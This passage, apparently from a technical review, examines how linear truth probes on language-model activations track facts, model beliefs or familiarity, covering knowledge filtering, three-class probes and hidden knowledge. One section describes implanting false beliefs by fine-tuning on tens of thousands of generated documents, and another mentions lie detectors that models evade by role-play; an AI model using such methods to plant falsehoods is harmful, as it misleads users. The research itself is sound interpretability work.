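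Model labels can also change with the surrounding text. In the July 2026 version of their study, Dies and colleagues placed 100 invented statements in the prompt before asking models whether a real statement was true. For city locations, the median model stopped accepting about half of the true statements it had accepted before. Relabelling invented statements in a probe's training data had a much smaller effect, with median losses under 2% for cities and under 8% for word definitions. These losses were smaller than in earlier versions of the study. Anyone collecting model labels should therefore ask about each statement separately, with nothing else in the prompt.

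### Simple facts and exam questions

If unknown facts in the training data make a probe much worse, a probe trained on facts the model knows might beat one trained on harder material, even when both are tested on the harder material. Bao, Zhang and colleagues found a result of this kind with Llama-3.1-8B in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025). They trained four types of probe on simple affirmative and negated statements about six topics, including cities, element symbols and Spanish–English translations.

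They tested these probes on MMLU, taking 50 questions from each of its 57 subjects and pairing each question once with the correct answer and once with a wrong answer. They also trained new probes on 70% of these 5,700 pairs and tested them on the other 30%. The probes trained on simple statements generally had a higher AUC than the new probes, although their training data included no exam questions.

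This is surprising, because probes usually do best on the kind of data they trained on. Gaps in the model's knowledge could explain it. If Llama knew 95% of the simple facts and 60% of the exam answers, and had no contrary beliefs, then by the signal-to-noise formula the exam data would need about 2.5 times as many examples to give an equally clear direction. The exam data had only 3,990 examples, fewer than the 4,096 numbers in each of this model's activations, so an unregularised logistic regression could have memorised every label, including those for answers the model didn't know. This explanation also fits Haller and colleagues' finding that probes do better on MMLU questions the model answers correctly, although their filter changed the test questions too.

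But Bao and colleagues did not measure which facts the model knew, and the two training sets differed in several other ways.

- **Layer.** They used layer 12 because it best separated true and false simple statements, and a different layer might have suited exam questions better. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* shows how much this can matter. Probes trained on affirmative statements in layers 4 to 10 ranked negated statements almost exactly backwards, but those from middle layers transferred well.
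- **Negation.** The simple statements included negated versions, and the exam questions had no equivalent. Marks and Tegmark found that training on statements and their opposites improves transfer to other datasets.
- **Variety.** The exam training data averaged 70 pairs per subject, across subjects with very different vocabulary. The simple statements followed a few short templates, so less of the variation in their activations had nothing to do with truth.

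Any of these could have produced the result even if the model knew every fact. The study is good evidence that simple statements make useful training data, but it doesn't show whether they are useful because the model knows them. To find out, one could train a probe on the MMLU questions the model knows and compare it with one trained on an equally large random sample of MMLU questions.

### The missing experiment

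A fuller version of this test would start with a large pool of statements on several topics, with one true and one false statement for each name. The researchers would set aside some of the names for testing, and use open-ended questions to sort all the statements into known, contrary and unknown for one model. They would then fit the same kind of probe, at the same layer and with the same regularisation, to several training sets:

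- all the training statements, with world labels
- only the known statements
- a random sample of all the statements, with as many true and false ones from each topic as the known set has
- the known statements, with some labels flipped at random
- statements that a different model knows, cut to the same size and balance.

The random sample is the most important control because the known-only set has cleaner labels than the full set but is also smaller. A researcher can compare those two sets to decide whether to filter an existing dataset, but the result combines the benefit of cleaner labels with the drawback of having less data. Comparing the known-only set with the random sample shows how much harm the unknown and contrary statements do.

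We can predict how large these effects are using the simplified 4,096-number model from earlier, a difference-of-means probe and the running example's mix of statements. The table gives the expected accuracy on new known statements.

| Training set | Pool of 1,000 | Pool of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| All statements | 88.3% | 96.7% |
| Known statements only | 90.7% | 97.0% |
| Random 80% of statements | 86.5% | 96.4% |

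Filtering the smaller pool gains 2.4 percentage points over using everything and 4.2 over random removal. Filtering the larger pool gains only 0.3 and 0.6 points, so the experiment should cover a range of sizes. Some evidence suggests that size stops mattering fairly early. In their work on hidden knowledge, Gekhman and colleagues found that a probe trained on 1,000 questions performed very similarly to one trained on 2,000, although they used only questions the model knew.

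Measuring differences this small requires a large test set. If the two probes made independent errors, the margin of error on the 2.4-point gap would be about 2.7 points with 1,000 known test statements and about 1.2 points with 5,000. The real margins should be smaller, because both probes would score the same statements and tend to get the same ones wrong. The researchers should also repeat the training with many different samples, since any one sample may be unusually good or bad.

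The flipped labels would show whether unknown facts behave like ordinary noise. In the simplified model, flipping 12.5% of the labels on the known statements should reduce accuracy to 86.5%, the same as for the random sample. If the random sample did clearly worse than that, concentrating the errors on unfamiliar statements would be doing extra harm. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) provides a precedent, with a dataset that includes several versions of the training labels, each about 15% wrong. In one version the errors are random flips. In others they come from human annotators who disagreed with the final label, so the errors depend on the example.

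Known facts tend to be famous and easy to state, so a filter might help mainly by removing obscure names and badly worded statements. Filtering with the list from a different model would test this. If that list worked just as well, the benefit would come from the quality of the statements, and a researcher could use one filtered dataset for many models.

A comparison should test all the probes on the same statements, with separate scores for statements the model knows, statements it has false beliefs about, statements it has no knowledge of, and a topic absent from training. The false beliefs are essential because the model's beliefs match the facts on statements it knows, so those statements alone can't show which of the two a probe tracks. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) discusses earlier work that found a similar ambiguity in probes fitted only where a model answers truthfully, which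 could be tracking either the correct answer or the model's upcoming output.

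## Does the probe detect truth, the model's belief or familiarity?

A truth probe could classify known statements correctly by tracking the facts, the model's beliefs, or how often the names in a statement appear together in text. These properties usually coincide on simple statements, so researchers need to test a probe on statements where they differ to find out which one it detects. The table shows how an ideal detector of each property would classify five statements.

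| Statement | The facts | The model's beliefs | Familiar pairs of names |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris is in France" | True | True | True |
| "Paris is in Peru" | False | False | False |
| "Paris is not in France" | False | False | True |
| "Bissau is in Congo", for a model that believes it | False | True | True |
| A correct statement about a town the model has never met | True | No view | False |

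Negations show whether a probe relies on familiar pairs, and statements the model is wrong about show whether it tracks the model's beliefs or the facts. When the model doesn't know whether statements are true, no probe can match the facts except by luck, but a probe that detects belief should give scores near 0, while one that detects familiar pairs should classify most of the statements as false.

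In the running example, the disagreement set has 125 statements: 50 contrary beliefs and about 75 wrong guesses. A probe that correctly identifies the model's beliefs 95% of the time, but matches its guesses only half the time, by chance, would agree with the model label on 47.5 of the contrary beliefs and 37.5 of the guesses, or 68% of the set. That score makes a good belief detector look mediocre, so researchers should score the contrary beliefs separately. With only 50 contrary beliefs, a score of 95% would have a margin of error of about 6 points.

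### Properties that coincide with truth

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) argue in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* that a probe may learn a property that merely coincides with truth in its training data. They rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's probes for LLaMA 30b and tested them on negated statements such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The ranges below cover the three late layers they tried.

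| Topic | Original statements | Negations, with none in training | Negations, after adding the originals and another topic's negations to training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81–83% | 37–41% | 53–60% |
| Companies | 72–77% | 43–56% | 57–63% |

About half of the negated statements were true, so an accuracy of 37–41% is worse than guessing. A probe that relied on familiar pairs would make this kind of mistake.

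Haller and colleagues' results suggest that training on negated statements or choosing a better layer can fix much of this. But Levinstein and Herrmann also have a broader worry, which training on negated statements does not remove.

They point out that a usable training statement must be one that the model is in a position to know and that people can label with confidence. This rules out vague claims such as "France is hexagonal" and disputed ones about the effects of a minimum wage. Most statements that pass are also commonly believed, easy to verify online and socially acceptable to assert. A probe that detected any of these properties could score as well as one that detected truth, or even better if some labels were wrong. Azaria and Mitchell's dataset includes the statement that humans have five senses, which is widely believed but not clearly true.

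Researchers can use popular misconceptions to test whether a probe detects truth or common belief, because a detector of common belief will misclassify them. A knowledge filter keeps the misconceptions that the model rejects, so researchers can still run this test on filtered data. But the filter discards the misconceptions that the model shares, and researchers need those to test whether the probe detects the facts or the model's beliefs.

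An accurate probe may still not measure the model's beliefs. Levinstein and Herrmann compare such a probe to an investor whose uncle is always wrong about stock prices. The investor can make excellent forecasts by reversing the uncle's advice, but those forecasts are not what the uncle believes. Labelling statements by facts about the world rewards a probe for the same kind of reversal when the model believes the opposite of the label. For example, if a model's false beliefs cluster in one subject, a flexible probe can learn to recognise that subject and reverse its output there.

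One way to avoid choosing between world labels and model labels is to train without labels. Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), which Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022, takes each statement with its negation and trains a probe to give them probabilities that add up to 1 and are far apart. If p₊ is the output for the statement and p₋ the output for its negation, the penalty is

(1 − p₊ − p₋)² + min(p₊, p₋)²

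A probe can avoid any penalty by always giving 1 to the sentence without "not" and 0 to the sentence with it, whichever is true. Burns and colleagues tried to prevent this by normalising the activations of the two groups separately. Levinstein and Herrmann's probes still learned to do this, and their accuracy was no better than chance.

### When a representation counts as a belief

In a later paper, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for deciding whether a pattern in a model's activations is like a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A representation can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree, and they leave open whether any model has a representation that meets all four.

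For Herrmann and Levinstein, accuracy means that the probe's output should be mostly correct on subjects where the model ought to have true beliefs. They compare this to interpreting a stranger's language, where one would start with whether there are chairs in the room rather than with monetary policy. This standard supports testing probes on statements the model knows, because a probe's failure on a statement the model doesn't know is no evidence that it misreads beliefs. They treat detecting false beliefs as a later step, for methods that already work on true ones. They considered requiring only that beliefs be reasonable given the training data, but reasonableness is much harder to test than truth.

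A probe is coherent if its output stays the same when a statement is reworded and its probabilities are logically consistent. If it gives "Paris is in France" a probability of 0.9, it should give "Paris is not in France" about 0.1. Researchers can check this without knowing whether the statements are true. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but the probabilities of the two should add up to 1. A coherent probe can still track the wrong property, such as what most Westerners believe. Conversely, *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou) found that widely used measures of a model's confidence break the rules of coherent belief but appear well calibrated, meaning that their probabilities match how often the model is right.

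Uniformity means that one method of reading beliefs should work across subjects. Without it, a probe that works on cities would reveal little about the model's beliefs about medicine. Herrmann and Levinstein see weak evidence against uniformity in Marks and Tegmark's finding that affirmative and negated statements about cities can have different truth directions.

The use criterion requires the model to rely on the representation when it produces its output. Suppose someone asks a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple into the rain. If pushing the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false" makes the model recommend the newspaper, the representation is guiding its answer as a belief would.

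This standard is especially useful for contrary beliefs, because a model should act on what it believes even when the belief is wrong. If a model places Bissau in Congo, a researcher could ask it to plan a journey to Bissau and push the activation for "Bissau is in Congo" towards "false". A change of route would be evidence that the direction carries the model's belief, because the change would be hard to explain if the direction tracked only the facts and so already marked the statement as false.

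### The case for a third class

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad state the objection to world labels more formally. A dataset's labels follow one distribution, G_D, which reflects human knowledge. Labels that matched the model's own knowledge would follow another, G_M, which nobody can observe directly. Researchers fit the probe to G_D but interpret the result as if it described G_M. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad argue that this introduces a systematic bias, because the probe reflects the researchers' labelling choices.

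Whether the mismatch between G_D and G_M biases a probe depends on where it occurs. For example, facts the model doesn't know tilt the probe's direction towards familiarity only if they are split unevenly between the classes. A mismatch is therefore a reason to check for bias, but it doesn't prove that the probe is biased.

They also object to treating a probe's score as a degree of belief. A probability of 0.5 may mean that the model is uncertain, or that the probe can't detect a view the model has. With only two classes, the probe's output doesn't distinguish these cases.

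Their alternative is sAwMIL, the three-class probe introduced earlier. It uses the activations of every token because the final one may not carry the clearest signal. Training has three steps:

1. A support vector machine, a linear classifier that looks for the widest gap between two groups, treats each statement as a bag of token activations. It assumes that at least one token in a true statement carries the signal for "true", without being told which.
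2. The method picks out the highest-scoring tokens, but only from the part of the statement that settles its truth. In "The city of Riga is in Latvia", that part is "Latvia".
3. A second support vector machine trains on individual tokens, with the selected ones as positive examples and the rest as negative.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad repeat this for each of the three classes. They also apply conformal prediction, which uses held-out labelled statements to turn scores into a set of plausible labels. The set should contain the right label with a chosen probability, such as 90%, if new statements resemble the held-out ones.

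They compared sAwMIL with direct prompting, three binary probes and another three-class probe on 16 models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, with about 3 to 14 billion parameters. A binary probe has no "neither" output, so they counted a statement as "neither" if its conformal set contained both "true" and "false" or was empty. The binary probes still often confidently classified invented statements as true or false. The three-class probes did much better, and sAwMIL transferred best between statements about cities, medicines and word meanings.

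A binary probe can misclassify invented statements because its training constrains only the scores of true and false statements. The scores of invented ones depend on whatever else the probe's direction picks up, including familiarity, and can fall well inside either class. This is a serious weakness for using the probe on unscreened text, because a confident score does not show that the model knows anything about the subject.

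The comparison favours the three-class probes because their training data included invented statements. Much of their advantage probably comes from those examples rather than from sAwMIL's more elaborate method. The other three-class probe, an ordinary support vector machine, performed about as well as sAwMIL when both used only the last token.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also conclude that truth and falsehood are not opposite ends of one line. The directions that sAwMIL found for "true" and "false" were far from opposite, with an effective rank of 1.93. A value near 1 would mean that both lay along the same line.

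Training against a third class can produce this result even if truth does lie on one line. In the earlier example with two numbers per activation, known true statements lay at (1, 3), known false ones at (−1, 3) and unknown ones at (0, 0). Only the first number carried truth. If the three groups are equal in size, a difference of means between each class and the other two gives

w_true = (1, 3) − (−0.5, 1.5) = (1.5, 1.5)

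w_false = (−1, 3) − (0.5, 1.5) = (−1.5, 1.5)

These directions are at right angles because each must separate its class from unfamiliar statements as well as from the opposite class. A widest-gap classifier fitted to the same three points gives directions with a cosine of −0.8, which are closer to opposite but not exactly opposite. The measured directions therefore fit either a model with one axis for truth and another for familiarity or a model that represents truth and falsehood separately.

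To test whether models use these directions, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad shifted the activation along them just before the answer, as in "The city of Riga is in", and measured how much more this changed the probability of the correct ending than that of a random one. The standardised effect was 0.439 for sAwMIL's "true" direction and 0.155 for the difference of means. A binary probe called TTPD reached 0.411 even though it classified statements less accurately and transferred poorly. A direction can evidently influence a model's output without reliably indicating what the model knows, so testing whether the model uses it is not enough.

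### Invented names and real ignorance

The evidence for the third class depends on how well invented names represent real things a model doesn't know. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad made the names with a Markov chain, which generates new names based on how often one short sequence of letters follows another in real ones. They checked the invented cities against a geographical database. They suggest further validation with natural examples, such as events from after a model's training.

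Both names in a statement such as "Staakess is in Marbate" are invented. A model whose training data never mentioned Staakess may still have learned the name of every country in the world, in which case "false" would be a reasonable answer and not a confident mistake. "Staakess is in Peru" would be a better test, because the model could not reject it on the grounds that the country doesn't exist.

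Invented names may also contain unusual combinations of tokens. A probe could learn to recognise strings that look made up, and this would transfer between the three datasets because the same method generated their names. People do use the name of a real but obscure town, and it may have appeared a few times in the model's training data without the model learning which country the town is in. The activation for that name could lie between those for Paris and Staakess.

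The real cities in the dataset offer a way to check. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad chose the 700 most populous cities and another 700 at random from other places with at least 30,000 people. The smaller models probably don't know some of the random ones. A researcher could identify these with open-ended questions and see whether the three-class probe assigns statements about them to "neither". If it still confidently classified those statements as true or false, its third class would be detecting invented names rather than the model's ignorance.

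A single third class may also be too simple. *Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty* (2025) proposes that models have several kinds of uncertainty and reports that unifying them through further training helps a model predict whether it is correct. A model might represent a name that never appeared in its training data differently from a fact that its training sources disagree about, or from a question with no settled answer.

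An earlier three-way probe had a more natural source of unknown facts. *Does It Know?* introduces Uncertainty-detecting CCS (UCCS), which adds an "uncertain" class to CCS without using labels. Across a range of models and tasks, the probe was more accurate when the statements it classified as uncertain were left out. This shows that the class contains harder statements, but a statement can be hard because the model lacks the knowledge, the wording is ambiguous or the probe works poorly on it.

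Temporally Measured Events (TYMES) is a small dataset of true and falsified facts from dated news articles, built to test UCCS on facts that a model could not have learned. Researchers can select events that happened after a given model's training data ended. The people and countries involved are usually real and familiar, so the test separates ignorance of a fact from ignorance of a name. Each new generation of models requires newer articles, because its training data will include events that were unknown to the previous generation.

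Models can also have expectations about events they have not read about. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) wrote false versions of events that happened after Llama 3.3 70B's training cutoff. The real events were often surprising, such as the fall of the Assad regime in Syria, and when questioned, the model tended to favour the false versions, in which they had not happened. A probe's confident score on such a statement may therefore reflect a reasonable prediction by the model. True and false examples should be about equally plausible, or the probe will appear to detect facts that the model could only have guessed.

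### False facts implanted by fine-tuning

Slocum and colleagues used these events to study how deeply models can come to believe false facts. Their study also directly tests whether a probe detects the model's belief or truth about the world. For each false fact, they generated 40,000 documents that treated it as true, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers. They fine-tuned the model on these and an equal number of ordinary web documents. If the training works, the claim's model label changes to "true" while its world label stays "false".

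They then trained a standard truth probe, a logistic regression on activations from layer 35, using 200 general-knowledge questions with true and false answers. For each implanted fact, they checked whether the probe classified the false claim as true and the original fact as false. In a stricter test on a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, they trained adversarial probes to search for any direction that still separated implanted falsehoods from true statements.

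| Type of false fact | Example | Standard probe follows the implanted claim | Adversarial probe detects the falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the training cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Usually | No |
| Event before the cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Usually | For two of five facts |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Usually | Yes |
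| Obvious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Less often | Yes |

The standard probe's results suggest that it follows the model's beliefs when they conflict with the facts. Its training data came from general knowledge that a 70-billion-parameter model probably has, so nearly all the world labels would have matched the model labels. The probe could not have learned from those labels whether to follow the facts or the model's beliefs on implanted claims. This result is encouraging for anyone who wants to build a belief detector by training on statements the model knows.

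But telling the model the false fact in a system prompt, the instructions placed before a conversation, had much the same effect on the probe. The prompted models used the false claim when answering questions, yet often abandoned it when another model argued against it or when instructions told them to answer from common sense. The fine-tuned models mostly kept theirs. The standard probe did not distinguish a lasting belief from one the model had adopted temporarily. It may detect what the model is treating as true in the current text. This would fit the finding of *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* that many probes fail to flag falsehoods when a model plays a character who believes them.

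Some implanted facts also had no stable model label. A model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems but labelled it false when asked to find errors in a text. This model has no belief about the law under the MASK benchmark's definition, which requires consistent answers. A probe's output can't be scored against a belief the model doesn't have, so researchers should test an implanted belief with several kinds of question before using it to evaluate a probe.

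The adversarial probes were trained differently. Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in one model, then added 20 subjects on which they had implanted nothing. They trained each probe on 59 of the 60 subjects and tested it on the remaining one. The training data therefore included false statements that the model had been trained to believe, labelled as false. These probes identified most of the implanted falsehoods, which could mean that the model still represented them as doubtful.

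Alternatively, the probes may have detected traces of how the model learned the claims. Slocum and colleagues examined one probe with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into more interpretable features. Some features responded to hypothetical situations and others to how normal a text seemed. The generated documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages did, so the probe may have used that difference. The training data included implanted true facts to keep the probe from relying on such traces, and detection became easier when those facts were left out. The researchers warn that a probe's ability to distinguish a claim from genuine knowledge does not show that the model disbelieves the claim.

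This is a practical case of Levinstein and Herrmann's uncle problem. A probe trained with world labels on contrary beliefs may learn to recognise where a false belief came from, and may then fail on false beliefs with ordinary origins. A misconception that a model learned from thousands of unrelated web pages would not have the features of one implanted by a batch of generated documents. For the same reason, a standard probe that succeeds on implanted facts may not follow a model's natural misconceptions, so researchers should test both.

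### Whether the signal is specific to one model

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained a detector of fabricated names, dates and citations for each of five models, ranging from 7 to 70 billion parameters, on that model's own answers. Each detector worked almost as well on the other models' answers, with an AUC typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of its AUC on its own model's answers. If a probe reads what a particular model knows, one might expect it to depend more heavily on that model.

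A language model with web search labelled the data and agreed with a human annotator on 84% of 50 examples. Training fitted a classifier and also adjusted the models' layers through small added components. This made the detectors more powerful than ordinary linear probes, so they could have learned to process text in ways the original models did not.

Obeso and colleagues interpret the transfer as evidence that the detectors mostly capture general features of factuality. Familiarity could plausibly be one of these features. No model has seen the name of a fabricated court case in training, so the name could be unfamiliar to any model, whichever model wrote it. Fabrications may also share a style, such as suspiciously precise details, that a detector could pick up without any information about the subject.

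The other reading is that each detector draws on the knowledge of the model it is attached to. To assess another model's text, the detector's own model processes that text, and the detector uses the resulting activations, not the writer's. Transfer would then work because the models know many of the same facts. All the detectors did worse on text from larger models, which fits this reading, since a small model may lack the knowledge to confirm what a large one writes. But larger models may also make errors that look more plausible, which would be harder to detect by style or familiarity too.

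The transfer is less of a problem for truth probes than it may seem, because a researcher usually writes the statements and the probe is supposed to detect what the model reading them knows. But the result is evidence against the idea that these detectors depend on signs of uncertainty found only inside the model that wrote the text.

In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested more directly for information that only one model has. They trained linear probes on activations from the end of a question to predict whether a target model would answer it correctly. Some probes used the target's own activations, and others used those of another model reading the same question. The main experiments covered Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, with three sets of factual questions and two of mathematics problems.

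On the full test sets, the target's own activations generally gave little or no advantage. The probes may detect only public features, such as how difficult or obscure a question is. But the same result could occur even if both models' activations contain private information, because the models succeeded or failed together on about 80% of factual questions. A probe that perfectly predicted one model's success would therefore be about 80% accurate for another, even without any information specific to the second model.

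Ashuach and colleagues therefore tested the same probes on questions that one model answered correctly and the other did not. The target's own activations now predicted better in all nine combinations of model and factual question set, but had no consistent advantage in mathematics. On factual questions, the advantage was near zero in early layers and grew in later ones, which is consistent with a signal from each model's attempt to recall the answer. Mathematical difficulty may depend more on the structure of the problem, which is available to every model.

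The factual advantage was small. In a version of the experiment that also included a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, using Gemma's own activations raised its AUC on TriviaQA by an average of 0.034 across layers. The reported percentages imply a rise from about 0.50 to 0.53, so even the better probe was only slightly above chance on these questions. At the best layer, the advantage was 0.081.

The test also puts the other model's probe at a disadvantage. This probe partly learns signs that the other model will succeed, which help when the two models agree. These signs mislead it on the disagreement questions, because one model succeeds exactly when the other fails. The gap between the two probes therefore reflects both the benefit of the target's own signals and the harm from the other model's. It is still evidence that private signals exist, since probes that used only public features should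 do about equally well, but it probably overstates how much the target's own activations add.

Familiarity explains much of what these probes detect. Ashuach and colleagues replaced each question with a sentence listing only its names and nouns, and trained new probes to predict whether the model would answer the original question correctly. On the three factual sets, the new probes kept 54%, 75% and 74% of the original probes' advantage over chance. Names and nouns alone don't fully specify the question, so the new probes must have relied largely on how well the model knew the subjects or how difficult such subjects tend to be.

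Truth probes might depend more on the individual model, because a complete statement contains a proposed answer that the model can compare with what it knows. One could test this directly by fitting a probe to each of two models, using the same known statements, and then applying both probes to statements about which the models hold opposite beliefs. There should be many such statements, since Tan and colleagues found little overlap between two models' consistent errors. If each probe followed its own model's beliefs, the facts and the wording could not explain the difference, because they would be the same for both probes.

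## Does filtering discard knowledge that the model has but does not show?

Filtering facts by a model's answers works only if those answers reveal what the model knows. If correct information reaches the activations but not the answers, the filter will remove the fact as unknown. Researchers call this information hidden knowledge. A truth probe would be most useful for detecting it, because a user can get the model's other knowledge by asking. In *Language Models Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025) trained linear classifiers on activations at the answer tokens and reported that models sometimes encode the right answer while generating a wrong one. How much this counts against filtering depends on how common hidden knowledge is and whether a probe has to be trained on hidden facts to detect them.

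### Ranking correct answers above wrong ones

Gekhman and colleagues gave hidden knowledge a precise definition in *Inside-Out*. They take a question, its correct answers (such as "Paris" and "the city of Paris") and a set of plausible wrong ones, and rate every answer with a score computed from the model. The model's knowledge of the fact, relative to that score, is

K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs of one correct and one wrong answer)

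A K of 1 means every correct answer outranks every wrong one, and random scores would give about 0.5. External scores use only the probabilities the model gives to its output tokens, while internal scores can also use activations. A model has hidden knowledge if some internal score gives a higher average K than every external score, by a statistically significant margin.

Gekhman and colleagues tried three external scores: the probability of generating the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and P(True), the probability the model assigns to a proposed answer being correct. Their internal score came from a logistic regression probe. The table shows how Gemma-2-9B scored six answers to a question about who makes the Volvo B58. The Volvo B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine also called the B58.

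| Answer | Correct? | Probability of generating it | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | About 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | About 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | About 0 | About 0 | 0.002 |
| K | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

The probe ranks the answers perfectly but gives both correct answers a probability below 0.5. A truth probe with the usual threshold would therefore classify "Volvo Buses" as false. K compares answers to the same question, so a high K doesn't guarantee that the probe would accurately judge a single statement on its own, as truth probes often have to.

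The full study used about 1,700 test questions for each of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The questions were about spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels, which are hard to guess, and each question usually had one right answer. Gekhman and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers to each question, had another language model grade them, and added the reference answer if it hadn't come up.

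The probe gave a higher average K than every external score in all twelve combinations of model and question type. Its relative advantage over the best external score averaged 40%, with 57% for Gemma and only 14% for Llama-3-8B. Llama's gap was small largely because P(True) did well on it. P(True) was the best external score in every case, so the models could often recognise answers that they were unlikely to produce.

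For 9% of questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had not generated a correct answer in 1,000 attempts. A filter based on open recall would reject all of these facts. The models' greedy answers were right 21% of the time on average, so keeping only questions the models answered correctly this way would discard about 79% of them.

The probe could have succeeded on some of these questions without using any knowledge of the fact. Its positive training examples exactly matched names in a reference database, while its negative ones came from highly random sampling, so it may have partly learned to recognise conventional, well-formed names. In the test, an answer that the model never generated came straight from the database, so it could have stood out for the same reason. The comparison didn't include a classifier given only the text of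 the question and answer, which would help to measure this effect.

### A probe trained on known facts

The probe that revealed this hidden knowledge was trained only on questions the model had answered correctly. Each question came with one right and one wrong answer, both generated by the model.

Gekhman and colleagues chose this design because they saw risks in the two usual alternatives. If researchers invent the wrong answers, the model may assign them low probability, and the probe may learn to detect probability instead of correctness. If researchers label answers the model generates, the probe may only learn to detect whether the model knows the answer to a question.

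The design assumes that one correct greedy answer shows that the model knows the fact. This is fairly safe for questions such as whom someone married, where a lucky guess is unlikely. The design also assumes that the model has the information to reject the wrong answer it was induced to give. Using the probe to find hidden knowledge further requires assuming that the direction separating right from wrong answers on facts the model states also separates them on facts it doesn't state.

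The results support this last assumption to some extent. If it were completely false, the probe could have ranked unstated answers correctly only by relying on something like the style of the names. If it is only partly true, a different probe might find more hidden knowledge. Gekhman and colleagues point out that one successful internal score is enough to show that hidden knowledge exists, and that they did not look for the best one.

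Filtering the training data therefore need not stop a probe from detecting hidden facts. Suppose 30 of the 150 apparently unknown statements in the running example are hidden knowledge and have the same truth direction as the known ones. A filter would then remove 30 of 830 useful statements, which lowers the signal-to-noise ratio by about 2%, since √(800/830) is 0.98. Removing the other 120 unknown statements and the 50 contrary beliefs has a benefit much larger than this loss.

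Hidden facts might have a somewhat different truth direction. Suppose the average difference between true and false statements is (2, 0) for known facts and (0.5, 1) for hidden ones. A difference-of-means probe trained on the known facts would have w = (2, 0). Trained on all 1,000 statements with world labels, it would have

w = 0.75 × (2, 0) + 0.03 × (0.5, 1) = (1.515, 0.03)

Including the hidden facts turns the probe's direction, w, by only about one degree. With w scaled to a length of 1, the gap between true and false hidden statements grows from 0.50 to 0.52, so leaving out the filter barely helps the probe detect them. A probe would need far more hidden facts in its training data to learn their direction.

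Filtering the test data does more damage, because removing all 30 hidden facts makes it impossible to test whether the probe detects them. A researcher interested in hidden knowledge can train the probe on known facts but should test it on the facts the filter rejected and compare the results with those from ordinary prompting.

### Uncertain answers and misplaced thresholds

A probe can be more accurate than a model's answers without revealing facts that the model confidently gets wrong. *Cognitive Dissonance* argued this in 2023 using two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J. It compared the probability that the probe and the model each gave to the correct answer, and sorted their disagreements into three kinds.

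- **Confabulation:** the model gives a wrong answer confidently, while the probe is unsure.
- **"Deception":** the model is confidently wrong and the probe is confidently right. The name follows earlier work and does not imply that the model intends to deceive.
- **Heterogeneity:** the model and the probe do better on different groups of questions.

Suppose a model gives the wrong answer a probability of 90%, and a probe gives the right answer 55%. The probe counts as correct and the model as incorrect, but a probability of 55% indicates little evidence for the right answer. Much of the probes' advantage came from cases like this. The probes were better calibrated, and confident disagreements were rare on two of the three datasets.

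The table gives accuracy for GPT-J. The last column is for a weighted average of the two methods' probabilities.

| Dataset | Asking the model | Probe | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 61.8% | 62.5% | 62.7% |
| SciQ (science questions) | 84.1% | 88.6% | 90.5% |
| CREAK (true and false claims) | 50.4% | 71.0% | 71.3% |

Only CREAK had many cases of "deception", and the probe also made many errors there. GPT-J's accuracy of 50.4% suggests it may have favoured the same answer for nearly every claim. The researchers used a single prompt for each dataset and thought a better one probably existed for CREAK.

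Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) show in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* how a bias of this kind can look like hidden knowledge. They gave Qwen3-0.6B a set of premises and asked whether a conclusion followed from them. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and the rest differed from a valid one by a single change in meaning. The model answered "yes" every time, so its accuracy was exactly 50%. But a linear probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.964, even on logical structures absent from its training data.

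Most of that information had reached the model's output. Villuri and colleagues subtracted the logit for "no" from the logit for "yes", much as a logit-difference filter does, and this margin had an AUC of 0.887 without any training. Valid conclusions tended to have higher margins, but even the invalid ones had margins above 0, so the model always answered "yes". The average margin was 4.6 standard deviations above 0. Moving the threshold from 0 to about 2.9 raised accuracy from 50% to 81%.

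Larger models left even less for the probe to add.

| Model | Accuracy when choosing "yes" or "no" | AUC of the margin | AUC of the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 50.0% | 0.887 | 0.964 |
| Qwen3-4B | 92.3% | 0.979 | 0.989 |
| Qwen3-8B | 94.3% | 0.980 | 0.989 |

The remaining advantage was small but probably real. A probe was right on 63% of the 82 conclusions that the 4-billion-parameter model misjudged.

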